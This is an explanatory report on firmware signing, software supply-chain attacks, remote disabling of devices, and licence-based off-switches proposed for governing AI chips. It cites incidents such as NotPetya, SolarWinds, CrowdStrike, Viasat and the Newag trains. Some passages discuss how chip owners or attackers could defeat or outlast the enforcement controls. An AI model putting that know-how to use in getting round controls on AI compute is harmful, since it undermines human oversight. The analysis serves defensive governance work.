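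If the signer uses a one-time key for two different messages, a forger can take the earlier of the two revealed values for each digit and may be able to sign a third message. Restoring a signing machine from last week's backup can cause this mistake, because the machine will reuse this week's keys. NIST's rules for LMS therefore forbid exporting the private key from its hardware module. To protect against losing a module in a fire, a maker has to prepare separate trees in several modules in advance and join them under one public key.

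A thousand signatures is enough for firmware that changes monthly, but far too few for operating licences. Petrie assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 circuits that need a licence twice a day, which would require two billion signatures a day. At that rate, even an LMS tree with about a million one-time keys would run out of keys in 45 seconds. The authority would have to use another algorithm or sign the requests in large batches.

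In its 2022 timetable for national security systems, the NSA asked makers to prefer post-quantum firmware signatures by 2025 and use only those by 2030. It allows LMS, the similar hash-based algorithm XMSS, and the largest version of ML-DSA, but not SLH-DSA. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a wider deadline under the same programme, covering new equipment generally, falls on 1 January 2027.

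For other American systems, a NIST draft proposed discouraging vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. Gidney does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports those dates because he does not want security to depend on progress being slow. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch algorithms by the end of 2030. The chip in the earlier example would still be on sale after 2030 and in use after 2035.

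### Requiring more than one algorithm

A boot ROM can require all firmware to carry two signatures made with different algorithms. Suppose each algorithm has a 10 per cent chance of being broken during the chip's life, and the failures are independent. The chance that an attacker can forge firmware is then 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single algorithm. If the chip accepts either signature, as it might to make the transition between algorithms easier, the chance rises to 19 per cent.

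These figures depend on choosing algorithms that are unlikely to fail together. ML-DSA and LMS make a better pair than RSA and ECDSA, both of which Shor's algorithm breaks. A separate set of four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November shows why a maker might hesitate to rely on lattices alone. One describes a new quantum attack on ML-DSA and a related encryption standard, though Martin reports that it is purely theoretical and would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Results in the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Even algorithms based on unrelated mathematics can share a weakness, since both signatures usually begin with a hash of the firmware, and one faulty library might check both.

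Requiring two signatures also means that the maker can no longer update the chip if either key is lost beyond recovery. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of being lost this way, the chance of this happening is about 2 per cent. A broken algorithm does not stop updates, because the maker can still sign with it.

Petrie would have different licence-checking circuits on the same chip use different algorithms. Each circuit controls a necessary operation, so breaking one algorithm would not unlock the whole chip. Some circuits would share a secret key with the authority instead of checking public-key signatures. This avoids the threat from Shor's algorithm, but the authority then has to store a copy of every secret, as the company RSA did with its SecurID seeds.

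Petrie also describes a circuit that uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 random bits that the authority also knows, and each licence must contain the 50 bits the circuit requests. After about 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the stored bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the remaining bits of one request would take about a year at one guess per second. Mixing designs requires the authority to keep every type of licence available, because a chip missing one type would stop.

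### When the repair route is the way in

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm or key in devices already in use. Otto treats it as the real measure of readiness after the December announcements, and the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) presents it as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography. A web server may need only a software update, but a chip must verify any update to its own verification code, and that chain of checks leads back to the boot ROM.

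If the boot ROM uses ECDSA to check a second program, which then uses ML-DSA to check all other firmware, the chip appears to have post-quantum protection. But an attacker who breaks ECDSA can replace the second program with one that accepts any firmware. It would be safer for the boot ROM to check the second program with LMS. The maker could keep the LMS key offline and use it perhaps ten times in the chip's life, while using ML-DSA for ordinary releases. The chip would also need a fuse that permanently disables each old algorithm, or an attacker could label forged firmware as signed with the old algorithm.

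The maker has to finish moving chips to a new algorithm before the old one fails. Once it fails, the maker and an attacker can both sign valid updates for any chip that still relies on it, and whichever reaches the chip first can lock out the other. If 98 per cent of a million chips have updated by then, 20,000 are still exposed, enough for two clusters of 10,000.

As with EntrySign, some of those owners may have refused the update. A regulator could not rely on the chips' own reports to find those owners if the chips also sign the reports with the broken algorithm.

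## Software updates that carried destructive code

A signature check can work as designed and still let in a program that wrecks the device, if the program comes through a trusted supplier. In June 2017, attackers used the update service of a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, which destroyed data on computers around the world. In July 2024, a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, with no attacker involved.

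### From source code to installed program

Developers write an update's source code, and a build server compiles it into a program. The maker signs the program and copies it to distribution servers. Devices then download it, check the signature and install it, usually automatically and with enough privileges to change anything on the machine.

The signature protects only the steps after signing. If someone alters the source code or tampers with the build server, the maker signs the altered program and every device accepts it. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, covers tampering with the source code, the update mechanism and the finished program. A valid signature proves only that somebody with the maker's key released the program, not that the program is safe or even that the maker knows what is in it.

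### NotPetya

Many companies in Ukraine do their accounts with a program called M.E.Doc. The Slovak security company ESET (2017) examined every M.E.Doc update from that year and found a backdoor in at least three, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor sent stolen data and received commands through the program's ordinary update checks, so its traffic looked normal. ESET thought the attackers must have had the source code. CNCF's *NotPetya*, a short case note from an open-source software foundation, suggests they had probably also obtained the keys for signing updates.

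A first attempt in May largely failed, apparently by luck. The attackers sent out different ransomware on 18 May, but M.E.Doc had released a clean update the day before, and ESET suspects the update had already removed the backdoor from most machines.

The attackers struck again on 27 June, five days after the third infected update. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that someone had used an administrator's stolen credentials to change the settings of M.E.Doc's update server. For about three hours, the server forwarded update traffic to a machine outside the company, according to Rascagneres and Maynor (2017). The backdoor checked for commands every two minutes, so three hours was enough time to deliver them.

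After that, NotPetya spread without further updates. It copied passwords from an infected computer's memory and used them to log in to others with standard Windows administration tools. It also used EternalBlue, attack code leaked from the NSA, against computers without a recent Microsoft patch. It infected patched computers too where one administrator's password worked on many machines. These methods worked only inside local networks, but ESET traced infections abroad to private network links between M.E.Doc's users and their business partners. Ukraine's police counted more than 2,000 affected companies in the country, according to Cisco. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and worldwide losses ran to billions of dollars.

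NotPetya displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin to restore the encrypted data, but paying could not get the data back. Ordinary ransomware shows each victim an identifier that contains the decryption key in a form only the criminals can read. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that NotPetya's identifier was random data, so the attackers could not recover the key from it. Matt Suiche independently reached the same conclusion in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*. ESET (2018) attributes the attack to a group known as TeleBots or Sandworm, which the American government identifies as a unit of Russian military intelligence.

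The backdoor had also collected the registration numbers of the companies using each copy of M.E.Doc, so the attackers could have picked out individual victims. Instead, they released a program that spread by itself, so the damage started with M.E.Doc's customers but was not limited to them.

### Wide releases with few targets

By September 2019, intruders had broken into SolarWinds, whose Orion software manages business networks. The American government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They installed a program on the company's build server that replaced one source file with a copy containing a backdoor whenever SolarWinds compiled Orion, then restored the original. Developers who read the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the compiled software. Up to 18,000 customers installed it in 2020. The backdoor stayed inactive for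 about two weeks before contacting the intruders, who followed up in only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

In the ShadowHammer attack of 2018, hackers altered the update tool of the computer maker ASUS, signed it with genuine ASUS certificates and distributed it from ASUS's own servers. Kaspersky, which disclosed the attack in 2019, estimated that more than a million computers might have received the altered tool. But the code fetched further malware on only about 600 machines, which it recognised by the addresses of their network cards.

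Most recipients escaped serious harm because the attackers wanted to stay unnoticed. Nothing in the update systems would have stopped them from sending destructive code to everyone they had reached.

### Hijacked channels in 2026

Attackers sometimes need to compromise only the distribution of an update. On 2 November 2026, someone uploaded fake updates for cPGuard, a security program for web-hosting servers. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about 2,950 servers installed them in just over 70 minutes and ran them as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine. The fake update copied password hashes, login keys and cloud storage keys, and left a hidden way back in. The attack took about ten hours from the first probe. OPSSHIELD, which makes cPGuard, saw this as a sign of how AI tools speed up such work.

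The attacker had obtained the key that allowed uploads to cPGuard's update storage. Either the servers did not require a separate signature, or the attacker could produce one. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) notes that some servers may have been unaffected because they check for updates only at intervals.

Attackers had misused the update servers of AOMEI, which makes a Windows backup program, more discreetly. Martin and Greig (2026) report in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* that the attackers altered configuration files for minutes at a time between April and July 2026, then restored the originals. Anyone inspecting the server between attacks would have found only genuine files. AOMEI could not find the cause until outside researchers told it exactly when the tampering had happened. Those researchers, Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram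 (2026), found in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* that the backup program never checked a signature on the files. A public log would have kept a record that the attackers could not undo, but only if the program had refused files missing from the log.

### CrowdStrike's missing value

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs inside the Windows kernel to watch for attacks, and it loads early in start-up. In 2024 CrowdStrike released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Falcon also used small content files that described suspicious behaviour to look for, and CrowdStrike sent these to all customers' machines without staging.

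CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a detection template, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 fields when Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every test and earlier content file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. A new file on 19 July had a specific criterion in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of the list into memory it could not read, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had approved the file because it was also built to expect 21 values.

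CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But the effects were disproportionate because large organisations use Falcon on computers that run critical services.

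Withdrawing the file did little to help machines that had already loaded it. Many crashed at every restart before they could download the corrected version. Somebody had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file, often after typing a long key to unlock the encrypted disk. About 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

Loading the file on a single test machine would very probably have caught the fault, because Windows crashed the next time Falcon examined a message of the relevant type. CrowdStrike had run such a test in March with a different file, and relied on the validator for later ones. Even without a better test, sending the file to 1 per cent of machines first would have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines. CrowdStrike now tests every new file and releases it in stages.

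CrowdStrike stresses that the file was configuration data, not code. That is why it skipped the staged release, but it still crashed the machines. The rules for governed AI chips, such as a limit on cluster size, might also be sent as data, and would need as much testing as new firmware.

### Old programs that devices still trust

A maker that has signed a bad program cannot take the signature back, so it has to update every device to reject the program. This can be difficult on PCs. In July 2026, ESET (2026) described 11 flawed boot loaders that Microsoft had signed years earlier and that most PCs still accepted. They were shims, small programs that let Linux and other software start on PCs that trust Microsoft's keys. Microsoft signs the shim, and the shim checks the next program against a key from the shim's supplier.

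An attacker with enough control of a PC can defeat Secure Boot without a new flaw by replacing the current boot loader with an old one. This works even if the owner never used the old software. One such boot loader, a shim from a Finnish school examination system, would run on any PC that trusted Microsoft's certificate for other companies' programs. Another shim, from Oracle Linux, accepts a second boot loader with a command that loads unsigned code.

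ESET gives several reasons why such programs survive. PCs typically have only 32 kilobytes for their list of forbidden programs, and one incident in 2020 used up 10 of those kilobytes. The certificate behind the 11 shims expired on 27 June 2026, but PCs ignore that date during start-up. Nobody has a complete list of the shims Microsoft signed before a public review process began in 2017. Revoking the whole certificate would block all of them, but also sound Linux systems and recovery tools that rely on it.

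Microsoft added the 11 shims to its list of forbidden programs on 9 June, 113 days after ESET reported them. Newer shims use version numbers, so one short rule can block every release before a given fix. But the shim enforces this rule, and the old shims were written before it existed, so an attacker can use one to start a boot loader that a newer shim would block.

### Separate signing roles and repeated builds

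The Update Framework, a design academic researchers published in 2010, limits what a thief can do with any one signing key by dividing the maker's authority among four roles.

| Role | What the signature vouches for | Usual place of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys belong to the other roles | Offline, divided among several people |
| Targets | The hashes of the files that devices may install | Offline |
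| Snapshot | Which lists of files belong together, so that nobody can mix old and new ones | Online or offline |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest; the statement expires after a short time, often a day | On an online server |

An intruder on the distribution server can steal the timestamp key and perhaps the snapshot key. The intruder could use these to hide new updates from devices, but could not make devices install a new program, because that requires a signature made with the targets key. The cPGuard attack would have failed against this design if the attackers had not obtained the targets key. The SolarWinds attack would have succeeded, because the company itself approved the altered program.

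Reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file, are a defence against tampering on the build server. Independent groups compile the code themselves and compare hashes. If they had done this with Orion, their copies would not have matched the one SolarWinds released. But if attackers change the source code itself, everyone compiles the same backdoor and the hashes match.

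| Case | Where the harmful change entered | A check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Probably the source code, then the update server | Independent review of changes to the code |
| SolarWinds | Build server | Independent builds |
| ShadowHammer | The finished program, before signing | Comparing everything signed with a list of intended releases |
| cPGuard | Distribution server | A signing key kept offline |
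| CrowdStrike | A content file, by mistake | Loading the file on a test machine |

### Releasing to a billion devices

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small group of devices and watches for failures before sending it to a larger group. Suppose a maker updates a billion devices in five stages, reaching a total of 10,000, then 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and finally all of them. All the devices in a stage install the update at once. A fault in the update stops each device six hours after installation, and the maker needs another hour to notice the failures and halt the release.

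| Wait between stages | Devices with the faulty update when the maker halts | Time for a sound update to reach every device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 billion | 4 hours |
| 2 hours | 100 million | 8 hours |
| 4 hours | 1 million | 16 hours |
| 8 hours | 10,000 | 32 hours |
| 24 hours | 10,000 | 4 days |

With a wait of one hour, the stages give no protection, because every device has the update before the first one fails. Once the wait is longer than seven hours, the fault stays within the first stage. Longer waits also guard against slower faults, which matters because the maker doesn't know in advance how long a fault will take to appear.

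The first stage also has to be large and varied enough to include devices that a rare fault would affect. If a fault affects only one device in 100,000, perhaps because of an unusual accessory, a stage of 10,000 devices has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one. The next stage would include about ten affected devices.

Staged rollouts protect much less against a deliberate attack. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks, longer than any rollout schedule in the table, and ShadowHammer did nothing noticeable on computers outside its target list. An attacker could set destructive code to run on a fixed date, after every device had installed it.

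Automatic rollback reduces the harm from faulty updates that reach devices. The device keeps its old firmware, installs the update in a spare section of memory and goes back to the old version if the new one fails to start properly. If Falcon had discarded a new content file after a crash, most of the affected machines could have recovered without a technician. To recover from the fault in the example, the device would have to keep the old version for more than six hours and go back to it after later crashes too.

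Rollback also conflicts with the version counters that stop attackers from reinstalling old, flawed firmware. Once a device has raised its counter, it can't return to the previous version. It should therefore raise the counter only after the new version has run reliably, but until then an attacker can still install the old one.

### When waiting is dangerous too

Slow release is a poor choice when attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the update repairs. Suppose they take over one in every 1,000 unrepaired devices each day. With 24-hour waits, the billion devices spend a total of about 3.9 billion days unrepaired, and attackers take over about 3.9 million devices. Releasing to everyone at once would prevent this but would risk disabling all of them.

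If a hijacked device is as bad as a disabled one, releasing the repair to every device at once does less expected harm than releasing it in stages only if the chance of a disastrous fault is below about 0.4 per cent, or 1 in 260. Cutting the waits between stages to eight hours would reduce the number of hijacked devices to about 1.3 million and still confine the six-hour fault to the first stage. The first stage also gives attackers a copy of the repair to study while nearly every device still has the flaw.

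Engineers are also tempted to skip staged release when a change is urgent. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, was gradually releasing a change to protect its customers from a newly disclosed flaw (Cloudflare, 2025). Its engineers then found that an internal testing tool could not handle the change, and turned the tool off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, affecting websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic for around 25 minutes. The engineers had followed an established emergency procedure, but had never used it on that kind of rule. Cloudflare had suffered a similar outage less than three weeks earlier and had not finished building a staged system for such changes.

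If AI chips stopped working unless they installed new firmware every three months, as in the FlexHEG proposal, the authority governing them would face the same choice under a deadline. It could spread a routine release over several weeks. But if it found a serious fault in the new firmware just before the old version expired, it would have to rush out a replacement, extend the old version's expiry date or let the chips stop working.

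Owners who wanted to keep a flaw in the enforcement rules would choose the last stage if they could. The authority could assign chips to stages at random, but most chips would still wait until the last stage, and their owners could use the flaw until then.

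## Remote disabling by manufacturers, states and attackers

CrowdStrike disabled its customers' computers by accident, but many manufacturers can deliberately switch off the devices they make. They have used this power against looters, and solar inverters have stopped working during a commercial dispute. Attackers have used similar access to do much more damage. In February 2022 they disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe through the operator's management network. In October 2023 someone destroyed hundreds of thousands of home routers at a single American internet provider.

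### Five ways to stop a distant device

| Method | Who can trigger it | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| A command to stop | Anyone who controls the server or account that sends commands | A second command, if the device still listens |
| A withheld licence | The issuer, by doing nothing; also anyone who cuts the device off from the issuer | A new licence |
| A blocked identity | Whoever keeps the list of blocked devices | Removal from the list |
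| A destructive update or overwrite | Anyone who can write to the device's memory | A recovery program, if the attack left one intact; otherwise a technician or a new device |
| A condition hidden in firmware | Whoever wrote the firmware; after delivery, a date, place or distance sets it off | Anyone who knows how to unlock the device or can change its firmware |

An owner can avoid a disabling command or a block on the device's identity by keeping the device offline. If the device depends on an expiring licence, however, staying offline guarantees that it will stop working once the licence expires. Estonia blocked identities in 2017 when it suspended card certificates, and holders could lift the block by renewing them. The off-switches that Petrie proposes for AI chips, and that Nvidia opposes, would work by withholding licences.

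### Stolen harvesters and televisions

Russian troops occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in March 2022 and took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership. They moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya and found that the combine harvesters would not start, as Fylyppov and Lister reported in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Their report that the machines were locked remotely relies on one contact, whom they do not name for safety reasons. But Väderstad, the Swedish maker of some of the stolen equipment, also said that the machines had a remote lock, according to the German broadcaster DW.

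The thieves may have eventually bypassed the lock. The same contact said they had found consultants in Russia who were trying to do so, and experts cited by DW thought it was possible. The thieves could also sell the machines for parts.

Samsung blocked stolen televisions by serial number after looters raided its Cato Ridge distribution centre in South Africa in July 2021. When someone connects a stolen set to the internet, Samsung's server recognises the serial number and disables all the set's functions, the radio station OFM reported. A looted set that never went online would therefore have kept working. Samsung offered to restore sets it had blocked by mistake if the owner had proof of purchase, according to a company release reposted on the forum TheHelper (2021).

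Digital TV News' *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa* reports that the TV Block function was already present on every Samsung television. Only a list of serial numbers distinguished looted sets from the rest, so an intruder who could edit that list could presumably have disabled sets that had not been looted.

### Inverters in a commercial dispute

Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. In mid-November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed an error message. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, said the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests a dispute over who could sell Deye's products in America. Sol-Ark, an American brand that uses Deye's hardware and software, told heise online that it had no control over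 Deye's actions, but it offered the affected households a possible solution (*Photovoltaics*).

Deye told heise online that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had shown the message, and that it had not controlled them remotely. It said that each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised, and that these had failed the check automatically because they lacked American safety certification and should not have been sold there.

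BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports a wider affected area and says that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If that is right, the disabled inverters stopped because they received a refusal, and would have kept running without an answer. This is closer to a blocked identity than to an expired licence. It also weakens Deye's defence, because even if no employee sent a command that week, someone had decided which inverters would fail the check and what would happen to them.

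Blocking a device's connection to its manufacturer can be difficult. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, an automatic firmware update in Germany reached Deye inverters even when owners had blocked one internet address in their firewalls, and some of the inverters stopped producing electricity. The update seemed to affect mainly owners who had not connected an external relay, a safety part that Deye had supplied to meet German rules.

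### The locks in Newag's trains

The Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie in 2017. Four years later the operator hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul them. After the overhaul SPS could not get the trains to start, so it hired the security research group Dragon Sector, which concluded that someone had deliberately programmed the trains to stop. Michał Kowalczyk, a member of the group, said they were sure Newag was responsible, according to Notes from Poland (2023).

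Some trains locked when GPS placed them on the grounds of an independent workshop, and some after standing still for more than 21 days. One locked every year from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the November date matched an overhaul planned for 2021. Another train contained code to make it "break down" after a million kilometres, according to Railway Supply.

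Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings rather than the program, because a modified program would have needed new safety certification. For the same reason, they did not repair the train with the calendar lock. They also found that one train's computer reported its lock status to a device with a mobile modem. This suggests that someone could learn remotely that the train had stopped, but the locks worked without a connection.

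In its 2025 white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), Newag denies ever building in anything to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, since maintenance makes up only about 5 per cent of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It blames SPS for taking on the work without a software licence, and suggests that unauthorised tampering could have caused faults.

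The last suggestion is hard to reconcile with Newag's lawsuit against SPS and the researchers. Newag stated when it sued them for almost six million zlotys (about €1.4 million) that they had installed no modified software. Woźniak points out that this rules them out as the source of the locking code. Poland's computer emergency response team also found Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy. There is therefore strong evidence that the locks existed but only circumstantial evidence of who put them there, though Newag has offered no convincing alternative explanation.

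A hidden condition is the hardest of the five methods to guard against in advance. An owner who monitored all the train's network traffic would have seen no order to stop, and the firmware would have passed a signature check. Dragon Sector found the code only by copying the program from the trains and decompiling it, and Newag sued them for doing so.

### Access that nobody is known to have used

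In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. A new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong could receive updates remotely, unlike a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. The Yutong bus also had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, to the controls for its battery and power supply. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. According to ScandAsia, Ruter found no evidence that anyone had used the access this way.

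Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that the connection has no physical link to steering, propulsion or braking, and that updates need the operator's approval and cover only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. This does not fully answer Ruter, because a bus without power stops even if nobody can reach its brakes. The two companies also disagree about whether an update can change the power system, which another inspection could settle.

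The Yutong bus has only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter can isolate it by removing the SIM card. Ruter is also building a way to delay incoming signals and examine updates before they reach the bus. It expects later generations of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure.

A Danish review found no documented cybersecurity gap specific to Chinese buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026), which is compatible with Ruter's result. Sustainable Bus notes that the risk comes from remote updates, which European makers also offer, for example on the Mercedes eIntouro. Buyers still have reason to distinguish between suppliers if they worry that China could order the buses stopped, but not if they worry about criminals.

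In 2026, the Australian company Fortify Labs simulated how a manufacturer could abuse its access to a BYD Shark 6 pickup. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that the researchers assumed this access and did not try to gain it from outside. BYD objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). This objection matters for whether a stranger could take over the vehicle, but much less for what BYD itself could do.

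Inverters raise the same question on a larger scale. In *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (DW, 2026), Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose industry would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals, said that all inverter makers have "something like a kill switch". He said that a handful of Chinese makers had supplied the hardware for more than 220 gigawatts of European solar power, and that control of about 10 gigawatts could cause major disruption. Experts quoted in a 2025 Reuters report, republished by TechCentral, put the threshold at 3 to 4 gigawatts. By these estimates, an attacker would need to control only 1.4 to 4.5 per cent of that capacity.

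The same Reuters report said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Its two unnamed sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. DW knew of no case of Chinese inverters being used to shut down part of a European grid. The European Commission nevertheless barred EU funding for Chinese inverters in May 2026, though existing ones can stay in use.

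### The attack on Viasat

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, which gives authorised staff remote access to an internal network. They then reached the part of the network that operators used to manage customers' modems, and sent commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting key data in their flash memory.

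Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes a gradual loss of modems until about 04:15 UTC, then a much larger loss across Europe over about 45 minutes. Tens of thousands of modems went offline and did not try to reconnect, including most of those active in Ukraine. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had altered its firmware or misused its normal update process. The attackers therefore needed no signing key, because the modems executed any command from the management network.

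Other evidence supports Viasat's account. The researcher Ruben Santamarta compared the memory of an attacked modem with that of a working one and found a destructive pattern written across the attacked one (his blog, Reversemode, 2022). According to BTW Media, the security company SentinelOne analysed AcidRain, a program that wipes modems and routers, and Viasat confirmed that it was consistent with the attack. BTW Media also reports that Viasat has not published its logs. Britain, the EU and the United States attributed the attack to Russia.

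An earlier Reversemode article reported that the German company Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity because they did not need the satellite link to run.

Viasat stabilised the network within several days, but restoring the modems took longer. According to the summary of Viasat's later DEF CON talk, *Defending KA-SAT*, its engineers needed up to 36 hours to establish that someone had overwritten the modems' memory, and further attacks on the network continued for many weeks. Some modems were repaired over the air. Viasat said that a factory reset would fully restore the rest, yet by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was quicker. The modems' circuits were undamaged, but a modem was still bricked for any household that could not reset it.

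### The destroyed routers

On 25 October 2023, customers of an American internet provider began to report that their routers showed a steady red light and would not connect. Security Boulevard's *‘Pumpkin Eclipse’* (2024) quotes customers who identified the provider as Windstream. Within 72 hours, 49 per cent of the modems on the provider's network had disappeared from public internet scans. Support staff told callers that they would need a new unit.

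*The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, traced the event to Chalubo, a widely available program for controlling hijacked devices. The researchers do not know how the attackers got in, but suspect weak passwords or an administration page exposed to the internet. They never recovered the code that did the damage, but because the hardware had to be replaced, they infer that the code corrupted the firmware.

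Early reports, such as one by The Hacker News (2024), put the number of destroyed routers, across three models, at more than 600,000. In June 2024 Black Lotus Labs revised its account to "hundreds of thousands" and said the routers destroyed were mainly ActionTec models. The others may have disappeared from the scans because the provider disconnected them to limit the damage. About 179,000 addresses with ActionTec equipment disappeared between two daily scans, but this is probably an undercount because the attack began before the first scan.

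The revision also weakens one reason for calling the event an attack. Black Lotus Labs had argued that a faulty update would normally affect a single manufacturer's products, and the evidence now roughly fits that pattern. But a faulty ActionTec update should also have broken the same models at other providers, and the researchers saw the damage at only one. The malware on the provider's network is further evidence of an attack.

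Many of the customers lived in rural areas. Black Lotus Labs warned that they might have lost access to emergency services, farms might have lost remote monitoring during the harvest, and clinics might have lost access to patients' records, but it did not document specific cases of harm.

### What limited the damage

| | Viasat, 2022 | American provider, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | VPN appliance, then the operator's management network | Unknown |
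| Duration | About 45 minutes for the main wave | Up to 72 hours |
| Devices disabled | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of thousands |
| Outer limit | One consumer section of one satellite network | One provider's network |
| Repair | Remote update, factory reset or replacement | Replacement |

The Viasat attackers could disable so many modems because they could send commands to all of them through one management network and the same overwrite worked on each. Customers Viasat managed directly on the same satellite, including governments, kept their connections because the attack did not reach their part of the system, and this separation probably protected more modems than any security feature inside them.

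The router attack was limited at least partly by the attackers' choice. In October 2023, Chalubo had infected devices at more than 330,000 internet addresses worldwide, under about 45 control panels. Only one panel was used in the destruction. Whoever controlled the others left their devices running, perhaps because a hijacked router is worth more to a criminal if it still works.

Neither group of customers could easily repair their own equipment. A copy of the firmware that remote commands could not overwrite, and that the owner could start with a button, might have reduced both events to short outages. The owner would still have had to keep the device offline until the operator had shut the attackers out.

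In both cases, repairs depended on companies and networks that the attacks had not touched. Viasat's distributors could still take orders and deliver parcels, customers with dead routers could phone for help, and the makers could supply replacements from working factories. Viasat shipped its 30,000 modems over about five weeks, fewer than 900 a day. It could probably have gone faster, but at that rate a million replacements would take about three years. If the same attack had also stopped phones, payment terminals and the computers that run factories and warehouses, the replacements might never have arrived. Neither case shows how long recovery from such a failure would take.

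## Whether governed chips should stop or keep running when control fails

Viasat's modems stopped because attackers sent them commands, and the Polish trains stopped because someone had written a condition into their firmware. Under most proposals for switching off AI chips, a chip would instead stop unless an authority kept renewing its permission to run. Such a chip fails closed, so it also stops if the authority loses its key, servers or connections. A chip that ran until it received a stop command would fail open and keep running through the same accidents.

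A system that stops when control fails can do great damage even without an attacker. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people in Britain and Japan.

### Permission that runs out

In 2025, Petrie proposed an off-switch that would put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each AI chip. Each block would do a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and only while it has permission.

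1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero, so the chip cannot compute.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner passes these numbers to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each number with its authorisation key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
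5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops until it receives a new licence.

The random numbers prevent an owner from using a licence twice. Even after five years at two billion licences a day, a new number would have only about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of matching an earlier one. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5 per cent to the transistor count of an Nvidia H100.

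An attacker normally has to succeed only once, as Petrie points out, but here would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Having so many blocks also puts honest owners at risk, because a chip gives wrong results if even a few stop by mistake. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of rejecting a valid licence, about 1 per cent of chips would fail at each renewal unless the blocks could try again. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects ordinary chip testing to control the risk.

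Nobody has yet shown that the design works in practice. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) classifies such off-switches as technically plausible but still needing research and development.

### Why a stop command is not enough

Petrie chose licences that expire because no stop command can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A chip's allowance returns to zero at every power-on, so unplugging a smuggled chip for shipping would end its licence. The length of the licence therefore matters mainly for chips that stay switched on, such as those in a data centre whose operator defies an order to stop.

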